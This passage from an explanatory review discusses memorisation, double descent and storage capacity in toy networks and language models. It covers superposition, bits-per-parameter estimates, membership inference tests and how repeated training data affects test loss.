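What the networks memorise changes more gradually. Up to about 1,000 examples, most pairs of examples share no feature, and the network can store each example separately. With more data, shared features rule out exact memorisation, and the network stores clusters of examples that share features. In these clustered solutions, the examples form arrangements that the researchers call "triangles".

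Storing a cluster is arguably a step towards learning a feature. In a training set of 200,000 examples, each feature appears in about 200. If a network stored those 200 as one cluster, the other features in them would largely average out, leaving a direction close to the shared feature. The note doesn't report how well clustered networks handle new inputs, so it is unclear how much this helps them.

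The correction also changes the meaning of Jermyn's rule. Ten appearances per feature can't be the point at which features become the best way to fit the training set, because a memorising solution has lower training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when each feature has appeared about 500 times. Ten appearances is more likely the point at which training begins to find the feature solution. If so, the networks generalised between about 10,000 and 500,000 examples partly because the optimiser failed to find the better fit.

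Jermyn, Olah and Henighan blame the very small hidden layer for the optimisation failures, and they expect far fewer of them in realistic models.

### What remains of the double descent result

Henighan and colleagues explained the bump as a transition from representing examples to representing features. That can still describe the networks they trained, but features overtake memorised examples as the best fit at a much larger dataset size than the one where the bump appears. Nakkiran and colleagues define the interpolation threshold for a whole training procedure, so a bump that depends on the optimiser could still count as double descent under their definition, though we would learn less from it about networks that train well. The correction gives no test losses, and we don't know whether better optimisation would shrink the bump, move it or remove it.

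The best evidence that optimisation failure is not the full explanation comes from the original paper. Networks with more than three hidden dimensions trained much more consistently, but more data still hurt some of them. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023), an earlier study of the Hopfield networks that switch from storing examples to storing features, provides some further support. The weights of these networks come from a fixed formula applied to the stored patterns, so no optimiser can get stuck. This supports the claim that what networks store changes, but it is not evidence of a peak in test loss.

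In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran the toy experiment with 1,000 features, each present 1% of the time, and two hidden dimensions. They trained five networks at each of 22 dataset sizes. The table compares some of their results with those of a constant prediction, which is the average training example for every input.

| Training examples | Training loss | Test loss | Test loss of constant prediction |
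|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.999 | 1.195 |
| 50 | 0.801 | 1.009 | 1.011 |
| 200 | 0.932 | 1.248 | 0.997 |
| 500 | 0.961 | 1.534 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.975 | 1.058 | 0.994 |
| 5,282 | 0.988 | 0.9927 | 0.9926 |
| 40,000 | 0.992 | 0.9932 | 0.9924 |

There is a clear peak when each feature has appeared about five times, which agrees reasonably well with Jermyn's rule. But the training loss at the peak is 0.96, barely lower than the loss from outputting zeros. Because these networks are far from fitting their training data exactly, Sun and colleagues decline to call the peak an interpolation threshold.

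With 100 or more examples, networks of every size did worse than the constant prediction. The second descent shows that they stopped making large errors, but not that they learned anything useful about individual inputs. Sun and colleagues make the same point about their largest training sets. They trained for only 3,000 steps, compared with 50,000 in the original, so longer training might have given better results.

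Their explanation of the peak rests on a measure of how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. The measure was about 0.5 at five examples, 670 at the peak and about 2 on the largest training sets. Across all sizes, its correlation with test loss was 0.98. They prove that in least squares without regularisation, fitted noise adds the same amount, on average, to the error and to this measure. They have no such proof for the toy network and treat the match there as an association.

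Oversized responses seem the most likely immediate cause of the bump, and the enormous losses Jermyn reported support this. The switch from examples to features may explain why these responses occur at particular dataset sizes. One difficulty is that the original networks had their largest weights at about 30 examples, well before their bump.

### Does the picture hold in language models?

The best-developed link between the toy model and real language models concerns superposition and does not cover memorisation. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore trained a similar toy network in which some features were more common than others, and used weight decay to control how many features it represented. When the network represented all of them with overlapping directions, its loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of hidden dimensions. This is because the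 squared overlap between directions determines the interference error, and it averages about 1/m when many directions are spread evenly in m dimensions. The law held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not for very uneven ones.

They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the final activations into token scores. The squared overlaps between these directions again fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^−0.91, so doubling the width cut it by a factor of about 1.9.

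This is decent evidence that superposition matters in language models, although it doesn't establish the mechanism. It doesn't test data-point features, because the toy networks received new data at every step and so had no fixed training set to memorise. Liu, Liu and Gore also say they did not study how loss scales with dataset size.

Most newer work also does not test for a peak over dataset size. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, found that superposition made a toy network learn up to ten times faster, but they too generated new data throughout training. Sun and colleagues trained small language models in 152 combinations of depth and width. At budgets of 10 million parameters or more, the models with lower loss also tended to respond less strongly to their inputs. They did not vary the amount of data independently of model size,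 so they could not look for such a peak.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) covers a change from memorising to generalising in a small network learning addition modulo 53, a task with only 2,809 possible sums. The researchers estimated how many features the network was using, and the number dropped sharply just as it began to solve sums it had not trained on. One would expect such a drop if a few general features replaced many memorised ones. But it happened over training time with the data fixed, and the count can't show that any feature stood for a particular sum. The researchers describe the finding as preliminary.

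The closest evidence from a real language model is Merullo and colleagues' weight-editing experiment on OLMo-2. They argue that the weight directions used for memorised text differ from passage to passage, which would fit the toy model well. However, these directions are only partly separate from those used for other text. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most sharply curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. The experiment also studied directions in the weights, whereas data-point features are directions in the activations.

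Real text also differs from the toy data in that its features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words appear in passages of internet text. Related words formed clusters, and the overlap between them helped reconstruction instead of harming it. Clusters in a language model's activations would therefore not be enough to show that it had memorised groups of similar examples, as the toy networks did. To tell the difference, researchers would have to train language models on fixed corpora of several sizes and check, at each size, whether individual passages have their own directions.

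## How many bits a language model can memorise

Two groups have trained transformers on fixed text datasets of several sizes, but they measured loss and stored information and did not look for such directions. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models, which gave early evidence of double descent in language. Morris and colleagues later measured how many bits a model can store and used that number to predict the dataset size at which test loss peaks.

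### Translation models that did worse with more data

The translation models were six-layer transformers that read a sentence in one language and predicted its translation token by token. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the layers' width and trained each model for 80,000 steps. They didn't use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but they used label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a tenth of its probability for tokens other than the correct one. The German–English text came from TED talks. A second dataset, with 200,000 English–French sentences, also produced a peak in test loss as the models grew.

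Training these models on 18,000 German–English samples instead of 4,000 made them worse at intermediate widths. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that test loss peaked at a greater width with the larger set, and in this range the shift outweighed the benefit of more text. At other widths, the larger set generally gave a lower test loss.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports similar peaks for both language pairs, without dropout or weight decay. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) reports one for 4,000 German–English samples and notes that early stopping can greatly reduce it. In translation, the source sentence removes much of the uncertainty about the next token, so the model sizes at which these peaks occurred are a poor guide to where an ordinary language model would peak.

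Predicting the peak requires knowing how much a model can fit. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that a model's ability to fit random labels is not enough to predict it, because false labels and longer training both move the peak. Morris and colleagues address part of this problem by measuring both the information in the dataset and the model's capacity.

### Memorisation as compression

The method uses the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, a standard technique called arithmetic coding can use the model to compress the text to about −log₂ p bits. Memorised text gets a high probability and therefore a short code.

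A short code doesn't prove memorisation, however. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training document that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and then gives the answer. A model that can do arithmetic would predict the answer well without having seen it. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the data. The trained model's "unintended memorisation" of a text x is

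max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x)).

A trained model's memorisation of a text is measured by how many fewer bits it needs to encode the text than a reference model does. Anything else the trained model has learned about the text counts as generalisation. For example, at 2.56 nats per token, the reference model needs about 236 bits to encode a 64-token passage. If the trained model needs only 36, it has memorised about 200 bits of that passage.

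The measured amount of memorisation depends on the reference model, because more counts as memorised when the reference is weak. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used two reference models. One was the same size as the model being measured and was trained on the whole dataset. The other, the "oracle", was the model with the lowest loss on held-out text.

### The plateau on random strings

To measure capacity without generalisation, they trained models on random strings. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. Because the strings were random, learning one sequence did not help a model predict another.

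In experiments with training sets of increasing size, models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorised the small sets completely. On larger sets, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers. The usual figure of 3.6 comes from a fit to the 16-bit models. Doubling the number format from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%.

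Each run made a million updates with 2,048 sequences at a time. A model with a million parameters reaches its capacity at about 5,000 sequences, so with a dataset of that size it would train on each sequence about 400,000 times. In one case that Morris and colleagues examined closely, the model stored about a fifth less than the plateau when the dataset had 4 million sequences, each repeated about 500 times, and nearly half less when it had 8 million, each repeated about 250 times. They expected these totals to keep rising with more training, and they describe all their estimates as lower bounds.

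### The peak on ordinary text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text, after removing duplicates. They compared the size of each dataset with the capacity of the model:

ratio = (number of passages × bits per passage under the reference) / (3.6 × parameters).

They report that test loss rose as this ratio approached 1 and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded capacity. This is sample-wise double descent, with the peak predicted where the dataset size matches the model's capacity. Loss began to fall at about 100,000 passages, depending on model size. At 2.56 nats per token, that many passages contain about 24 million bits, enough to fill a model with 6.6 million parameters. A token of text carries about as many bits as a parameter can store, so the threshold is roughly one training token per parameter. Small models predict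 text less well, so they have more to store per token and should reach the threshold at somewhat fewer tokens per parameter.

It isn't clear that the match is this exact for text. The paper discusses its plot of loss against the ratio in the section on text, but according to the caption, the data are random strings. No model can generalise to new random strings. The best possible test loss is 7.6 nats per token, which a model gets by treating all 2,048 tokens as equally likely. A fall after the peak would therefore mean only that the model had stopped making confident wrong guesses. A separate plot shows the losses on text, and according to its caption, double descent also occurs there when the dataset exceeds capacity.

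The evidence comes mostly from small models and very short passages, and Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other settings. They also tested the ratio on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, by trying to tell from the loss on a passage whether it had been in the training data. Detection was almost perfect on the smallest datasets, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98. These datasets had about 0.8 tokens per parameter, if the passages again had 64 tokens. At 7 tokens per parameter, the scores were 0.53 to 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This suggests that the ratio remains useful at 1.5 billion parameters, though the experiment was not a test for a peak.

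### Does a full model start to generalise?

Morris and colleagues attribute the second descent to the model's limited capacity. A model can store each passage separately until its capacity is full. After that, it can fit more text only by storing patterns that many passages share, such as common phrases or rules of grammar. These patterns also help it predict new text, so test loss falls.

This account fits the passages that a 20-million-parameter model memorised most strongly. They tended to contain the rarest words, and 17 of the top 20 included text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token. These passages had little in common with the rest of the training set, so the model had few shared patterns to help predict them.

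But the account explains the fall in test loss better than the rise before it. A model with almost no spare capacity won't necessarily predict new text worse. In least squares, very large weights cause the rise. Something similar may happen in these models, but the capacity measurements don't test it.

Models can also generalise before they have used all their capacity to memorise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied grokking, in which a model fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. They trained small transformers on half of all possible divisions modulo a prime number. Using the random-data method of Morris and colleagues, they measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which is about the most that a model with 55,000 parameters could memorise.

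For several primes, the smallest models that solved the task were slightly too small to memorise every answer, which supports the idea that a model without that capacity has to find the rule. However, somewhat larger models that had enough capacity to memorise also generalised without delay. Grokking appeared only in still larger models, near the size at which memorising random answers became faster than learning the rule. Across ten primes, using this size to predict where grokking began gave almost exactly the right order, but the predicted sizes were about 48% too large.

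Morris and colleagues use "grokking" differently, for the improvement that begins when the dataset exceeds the model's capacity, but the two studies' results still conflict on whether a model must be full before it generalises. The corrected toy model of superposition is closer to Song and Ye's result, because its networks switched to general features long before memorising stopped being the better fit. The comparison is only suggestive, because text has no single exact rule like modular division.

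### Other estimates of capacity

The best-known alternative to 3.6 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies and counted only the information in the facts, such as a person's birth date and employer. Capacity was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The wording could vary, so 1,000 appearances did not require 1,000 passes over the same text.

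In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits. Some sequences appeared far more often than others, as words do in natural text. Capacity again grew in proportion to model size, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

| Study | What the models stored | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
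|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Often many thousands | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 100 | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | About 40 to 4 million | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | Until memorisation levelled off | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two best-known estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower figures in the table are compatible with the higher ones, since a model that stores little in one experiment might store more with different data or longer training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a trained model, and gives a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter for one of them. For several other models, it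 measured zero on the largest dataset because 16,000 training steps were too few to memorise any sequence well enough to count.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showed each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings extensively. The smallest model width that could store every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the linear growth found in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

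But they counted the embedding table separately. This table holds a list of numbers for every entity and grew with the number of facts. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits, so the other parameters could not by themselves store an exponentially growing number of facts. The result is about how wide a model must be, and the limit on bits per parameter still applies once the table is included.

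### Do the damage peaks occur when the model is full?

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that a repeated pool does most harm when memorising it takes up a large fraction of the model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, memorising the most harmful pool would have taken about a tenth of the capacity of their 800-million-parameter model. The table extends this calculation to the smallest and largest models of Chudnovsky and colleagues. The bits per token come from each model's loss on new text, which measures what the model can't predict and would have to store.

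| Model | Worst pool (tokens) | Bits per token | Bits in pool | Capacity (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million (2026) | 50,000 | 6.9 | 0.35 million | 122 million | 0.3% |
| 344 million (2026) | 4.5 million | 4.3 | 19 million | 1.2 billion | 1.6% |
| 800 million (2022) | 100 million | 2.9 | 290 million | 2.9 billion | 10% |

None of these pools comes close to filling the model's capacity. A lower capacity estimate of 1 bit per parameter would raise the shares to 1%, 6% and 36%, but the largest would still be about 35 times the smallest. The shares for the two models from 2026 differ more than fivefold, even though both models had the same number of training tokens per parameter. If damage peaked when the pool took up a particular fraction of capacity, the shares should be similar.

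As with the 2022 model, the lost capacity is too small to account for the harm. According to the 2026 loss curve, making the largest model 1.6% smaller would raise its loss by about 0.006 nats, but its loss rose by about 0.08 nats at the worst repeat count.

The capacity explanation does not fit all the results, even if a model can use only part of its capacity after so few exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing facts with seven times as much "junk" text reduced the capacity for those facts 20-fold at 100 exposures, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 344-million-parameter model could store 17 million bits, close to the 19 million in its worst pool. But the 800-million-parameter model could store only 40 million of the 290 million bits in its worst pool, whereas Hernandez and colleagues found that damage peaked as training loss on the pool approached zero. Reduced capacity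 also does not explain why the worst pool was larger in longer runs, where the number of exposures stayed about the same.

The speed of memorisation may matter more than the capacity it uses. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, even though the data was random and had no patterns to exploit. When the researchers replaced all the sequences halfway through training, the models learned the new set faster than the first, and the largest one-layer model memorised some sequences after a single presentation. If the same holds for text, it could help explain why the worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 to 155 as models grew.

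It doesn't yet predict those numbers. In Song and Ye's experiments, the number of passes needed to memorise a dataset depended on how much of the model's capacity the dataset required, rising from about 15 passes for 2% to about 3,000 for half. By that rule, the 34-million-parameter model should have memorised its tiny pool within about a dozen passes, but its damage peaked at around 1,400. Song and Ye's models trained only on the data to be memorised, whereas a language model sees much new text between two copies of a document and may partly forget the first.

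The method of Morris and colleagues could help settle this. Using a model trained without repetition as the reference, researchers could measure how many bits of the pool a damaged model of the same size had stored at each repeat count. If filling the model causes the damage, test loss should be highest at the repeat count where the model has stored the most bits.

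## Why one pass over the data stays far from the threshold

A language model can fit its training data exactly only if it is trained on the data enough times and has enough capacity to store it. A model trained for one pass over a very large corpus meets neither condition. The two conditions are independent, and some earlier models had enough capacity but were not trained on their data enough times.

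### Every new batch works as a test

Suppose a model has trained for 1,000 steps. Its parameters depend on the first 1,000 batches and on nothing in batch 1,001. If the developers shuffled the corpus and removed duplicates, the next batch is as new to the model as held-out text. On average, then,

loss on the next batch, before the update = test loss.

Training loss measured over a single pass through the data can't approach zero while test loss stays high, as it did in the image classifiers of Nakkiran and colleagues. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for the Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They used smoothed training loss in place of test loss because their corpus held more tokens than the runs used.

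The gradient on a fresh batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss, so a small step tends to lower the test loss. Repeated passes over a fixed dataset instead lower the loss on that sample, partly by fitting its noise. In one-pass training, test loss can still rise for other reasons, such as too high a learning rate, but the training loss would then rise with it.

Duplicates in the data weaken this argument. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model with about a billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, or 0.89 of a pass over each source, so training never reused a document. But two of the sources are filtered web collections that partly overlap, and the developers didn't remove near-duplicates between them, so even this run must have repeated some text.

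The argument also covers only the loss recorded before each update. After training, the model may do better on text it has seen than on new text. The model's capacity, rather than the single pass alone, limits that difference.

### More text than a model can store

At a loss of 2 nats per token, each token carries about 2.9 bits that the model can't predict. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure Morris and colleagues measured on random strings, a model could memorise

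3.6 / 2.9 = about 1.25 tokens per parameter.

Compute-optimal training uses 20 tokens per parameter, which is 16 times as much text as the model could store. Many models train on much more. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is 1,875 tokens per parameter, or about 1,500 times its capacity.

These multiples depend on two uncertain numbers, so the table varies both.

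| Bits stored per parameter | Loss (nats per token) | Tokens stored per parameter | Compute-optimal run, multiple of capacity | 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, multiple of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2 | 1.25 | 16 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 29 | 2,700 |
| 3.6 | 1 | 2.5 | 8 | 750 |
| 16 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 340 |

The first row extrapolates a measurement from small transformers to models hundreds of times larger. It also assumes that the training text has no duplicates and that the model would have to store all 2 nats. The last row gives the maximum capacity of 16-bit parameters, since it assumes that every bit stores text. Even then, a compute-optimal run has more than three times as much text as the model could hold.

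The true multiples for a one-pass run are probably higher than those in the first row. Allen-Zhu and Li measured only about 1 bit of stored knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times, and a model should store less after seeing each fact once.

But the capacity argument does not cover every large model. Hoffmann and colleagues list Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, or about half a token per parameter. By the arithmetic above, it had room for more than twice its training text. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, also had just enough room for all of its training text. If these models stayed far from fitting their data, it was because they were trained on most of it so few times.

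*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports an early result that agrees with the arithmetic for smaller models. Models were trained with dropout until test loss stopped falling. On 22 billion tokens, models with fewer than a billion parameters overfitted very little, and the largest models were expected to overfit mildly. On a subset of about 20 million tokens, models began overfitting very early.

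### What "overparameterised" means

In ordinary pretraining, large language models are on the side of the interpolation threshold where data exceeds capacity. Their success is often explained by saying that they are heavily overparameterised and therefore lie beyond the threshold, on the second descent, but this is wrong for ordinary pretraining. The mistake is easy to make because "overparameterised" has several meanings.

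In the theory of double descent, the threshold usually refers to interpolation. For interpolation, Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, require a model complex enough to fit its training data and training that brings it to an exact or near-exact fit. They say that large-scale language model pretraining is not a standard case, since it often makes one or a few passes over the data and need not reach near-zero loss. They add that such models can still memorise a substantial amount.

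Other papers compare counts. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), for example, calls a model overparameterised if it has more parameters than training examples. This works for least squares, where each example is one number to fit, but for text the answer depends on what counts as an example. *OPEN-1B*'s developers cut their text into about 98 million windows of 4,096 tokens. The model has ten parameters per window but 400 tokens per parameter, so it looks overparameterised if each window is an example and underparameterised if each token is. Measuring in bits removes the ambiguity, because ten parameters can store about 37 bits, far fewer than the nearly 12,000 in a window.

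"Overparameterised" can also mean too large for the available compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the biggest models of the time were "significantly undertrained" and that smaller ones trained on more text would have done better with the same compute. A model can be too large for its compute budget without having fitted its training data.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the number of dimensions in a model with the number of skills it has to learn. It says the case for ever larger models rests on the assumption that language models are still underparameterised, with too few dimensions to keep all their skills separate. This sense of "underparameterised" is close to superposition and doesn't depend on how much training text the model could recite.

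*Position* (2024), a paper on the theory of language models, contrasts the interpolation regime with a "saturation regime", its name for the pretraining case, in which training and test loss are both low and the model has reached the minimum of the test loss. "Low" here means close to the limit set by the unpredictability of text, which is well above zero. The contrast is useful, although reaching the minimum is an idealisation, since larger models and more data still lower the test loss.

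Larger models can do better without any second descent. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, the second term is the cost of a limited model, and the third is the cost of limited training. With positive constants, both costs shrink steadily as N and D grow, so the formula can't produce a peak. In the least-squares example, 16 samples per parameter are enough to bring the error within 7% of the noise.

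### Can anyone detect the training text?

If a model had fitted its training data, its loss on that text would be near zero, and a developer could easily tell that text from new text with a loss of 2 nats per token. Membership inference tests, such as the loss-based one Morris and colleagues used, are meant to distinguish training text from new text in this way.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several of these tests on pretrained language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this partly to the combination of a large dataset and few training iterations, which fits the arithmetic above, and partly to the fuzzy boundary between training text and other text, since a held-out passage may closely resemble one the model has seen. A failed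 test therefore doesn't show that the model stored nothing, but it is hard to reconcile with near-zero training loss.

The law that Morris and colleagues fitted to their detection results predicts that a loss-based test does no better than chance at 100 or more tokens per parameter. They also gave models the start of a training passage and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate on unseen passages, so the remaining successes came from text that was predictable anyway.

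Stronger tests do find traces of training data. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models on web text to judge whether a model's response to a passage was unusual. The method did better than guessing on models of 10 million to a billion parameters, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that detection works only when the tester pools evidence from many documents.

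The capacity estimate predicts weak traces. If the 8-billion-parameter model used all its capacity to memorise 15 trillion tokens evenly, it could keep about 2 of the roughly 2,900 bits in each 1,000-token document. In a compute-optimal run, it could keep 180 bits per document. Real memorisation is uneven, so a few documents may leave much stronger traces than these averages.

### Delayed generalisation in pretraining

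Two studies report something like grokking in pretraining with little repetition. If models first memorised their training text and generalised much later, even one-pass training might go through a stage that resembles the peak of double descent.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. They counted a training sample as memorised once its loss became low and stayed near its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and specialised knowledge. Benchmark scores started to rise steadily only after many samples had met the memorisation criterion, and the delay differed between domains. After the loss on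 a group of samples levelled off, the model's choice of experts kept changing and became more similar across samples.

The researchers use "memorised" in an unusual sense. They point out that the loss on a sample may settle before the model has trained on it, and attribute this to the model interpolating or combining what it has learned from other data, which most people would call generalisation. Their clearest plots group benchmark questions by the step at which the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy is bound to jump at that step. The length of the delay then depends on which training samples they paired with which questions. The changes in expert choice don't show a gap between training and test loss.

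Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear what pretraining alone achieved, and that the earlier study had no validation split. They built one from pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a phrase such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens and checked every 100 steps how often each model preferred the correct sentence.

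For five kinds of grammatical contrast, the main model, with 60 million parameters, usually reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed ones. Random splits of the same sizes didn't reproduce the delay, but word frequency could still explain it. A phrase that appears in 200 million tokens probably contains more common words than one that doesn't, and a model may learn common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. The researchers also selected these five contrasts from 67 and left out a sixth eligible one that showed no delay.

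Neither result is double descent. In the grammar experiment, training loss fell smoothly throughout. Because the text was essentially new at each step, test loss must have fallen too, while particular abilities appeared at different times.

### How recent models are trained

The one-pass argument only partly applies to many current models, because their developers repeat some sources. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Its 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones. Training averaged 0.71 passes over multilingual web text, 1.51 over English web text, 2.11 over science and mathematics, and 2.32 over code. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from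 a pool of about 27 trillion.

The table compares these models with others whose developers published similar figures. Repeating a token adds nothing new to store, so the multiples count unique tokens only. They are based on an assumed 1.25 stored tokens per parameter, and they are upper limits because a training run may not use every token in its pool.

| Model | Total parameters | Unique tokens, at most | Average passes | Unique tokens per parameter | Multiple of capacity |
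|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 1 | 847 | 680 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 33.4 billion | 27 trillion | over 1.1 | 808 | 650 |
| OPEN-1B | about 1 billion | 0.4 trillion | 0.89 | 400 | 320 |
| Laguna M.1 | 225.8 billion | 27 trillion | over 1.1 | 120 | 96 |
| Loopie-20B, first stage | 20 billion | 0.57 trillion | 4 | 29 | 23 |
| Beam | 501.3 billion | 13.7 trillion | 1.73 | 27 | 22 |

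The estimates for mixture-of-experts models are less certain, because the 3.6-bit figure comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Counting only active parameters would raise Beam's multiple to about 470. With either method of counting, all six models trained on far more unique text than they could memorise.

A model can still fit a small source closely when the full dataset far exceeds the model's capacity. An 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token run. But the most harmful pools in the 2022 and 2026 experiments would have taken up at most about a tenth of a model's capacity, so a dataset can be hundreds of times larger than a model's capacity and still contain a pool that does damage.

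Poolside found "excessive repetition in high-value subsets" when training Laguna M.1. For the smaller XS.2, it used models to rewrite good text in new forms and kept a wider range of web pages. Reflection also repeated some datasets many times. In its smaller test runs, it cut the available data in proportion to the number of training tokens, so that each source received about as many passes as in the final run. Otherwise, these runs would have used mostly new text and wouldn't have shown the effects of repetition. The same number of passes doesn't cause the same harm at every model size, though, since the most harmful repeat count in the 2026 experiment fell as models grew.

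Fine-tuning is another exception, because the datasets are much smaller and developers often make several passes over them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for all training after the pretraining stages of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens. That would be about five times the capacity of the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 680 times in pretraining. If a company fine-tuned the same model on 10 million tokens of its own documents, the model's capacity would be almost 900 times the size of the dataset. With enough passes, the model could fit the documents exactly.

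The margin in pretraining may also shrink. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, expect data to become a tighter limit than compute soon. At low compute, training in their simplified model behaves as if all data were new. Overfitting can begin to matter once the model size that one-pass scaling would choose becomes comparable to the dataset size. For Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens, the capacity estimate puts the threshold at about 11 trillion parameters, 22 times Beam's size. Reaching it would take many passes over the whole corpus.

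## Training many times on a whole fixed corpus

Several groups have trained language models for many passes over their whole corpus, usually a small one. Unlike the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, these runs have no stream of new text to keep the test loss down. If language models have a second descent like that of image classifiers, it should appear in these runs. In most of them the test loss falls and then rises, and it falls again in only a few.

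### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports the final test loss of more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, trained without early stopping on subsets of the web corpus C4. Repeating the data a few times gave nearly the same loss as using new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a test loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion.

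To predict such results, they assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value each time the model sees it again. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the repeated corpus is worth as much as D′ fresh tokens, where

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

The constant R* sets how fast the value decays, and their fit gave 15.4. For four passes, R is 3, and each unique token is worth

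1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) = 3.73 fresh tokens.

Four passes over the 44 billion tokens, or 176 billion tokens in total, are therefore equivalent to training on about 164 billion fresh tokens. Sixteen passes are equivalent to training on fresh data 10.6 times the size of the corpus, and more passes can never raise that multiple above 16.4.

The researchers replaced the number of training tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula with D′. They applied the same kind of decay to parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique data, with a constant of 5.3. With both corrections, the formula gives the four-pass model a loss about 0.7% higher than the one-pass model's, close to the measured 0.5%.

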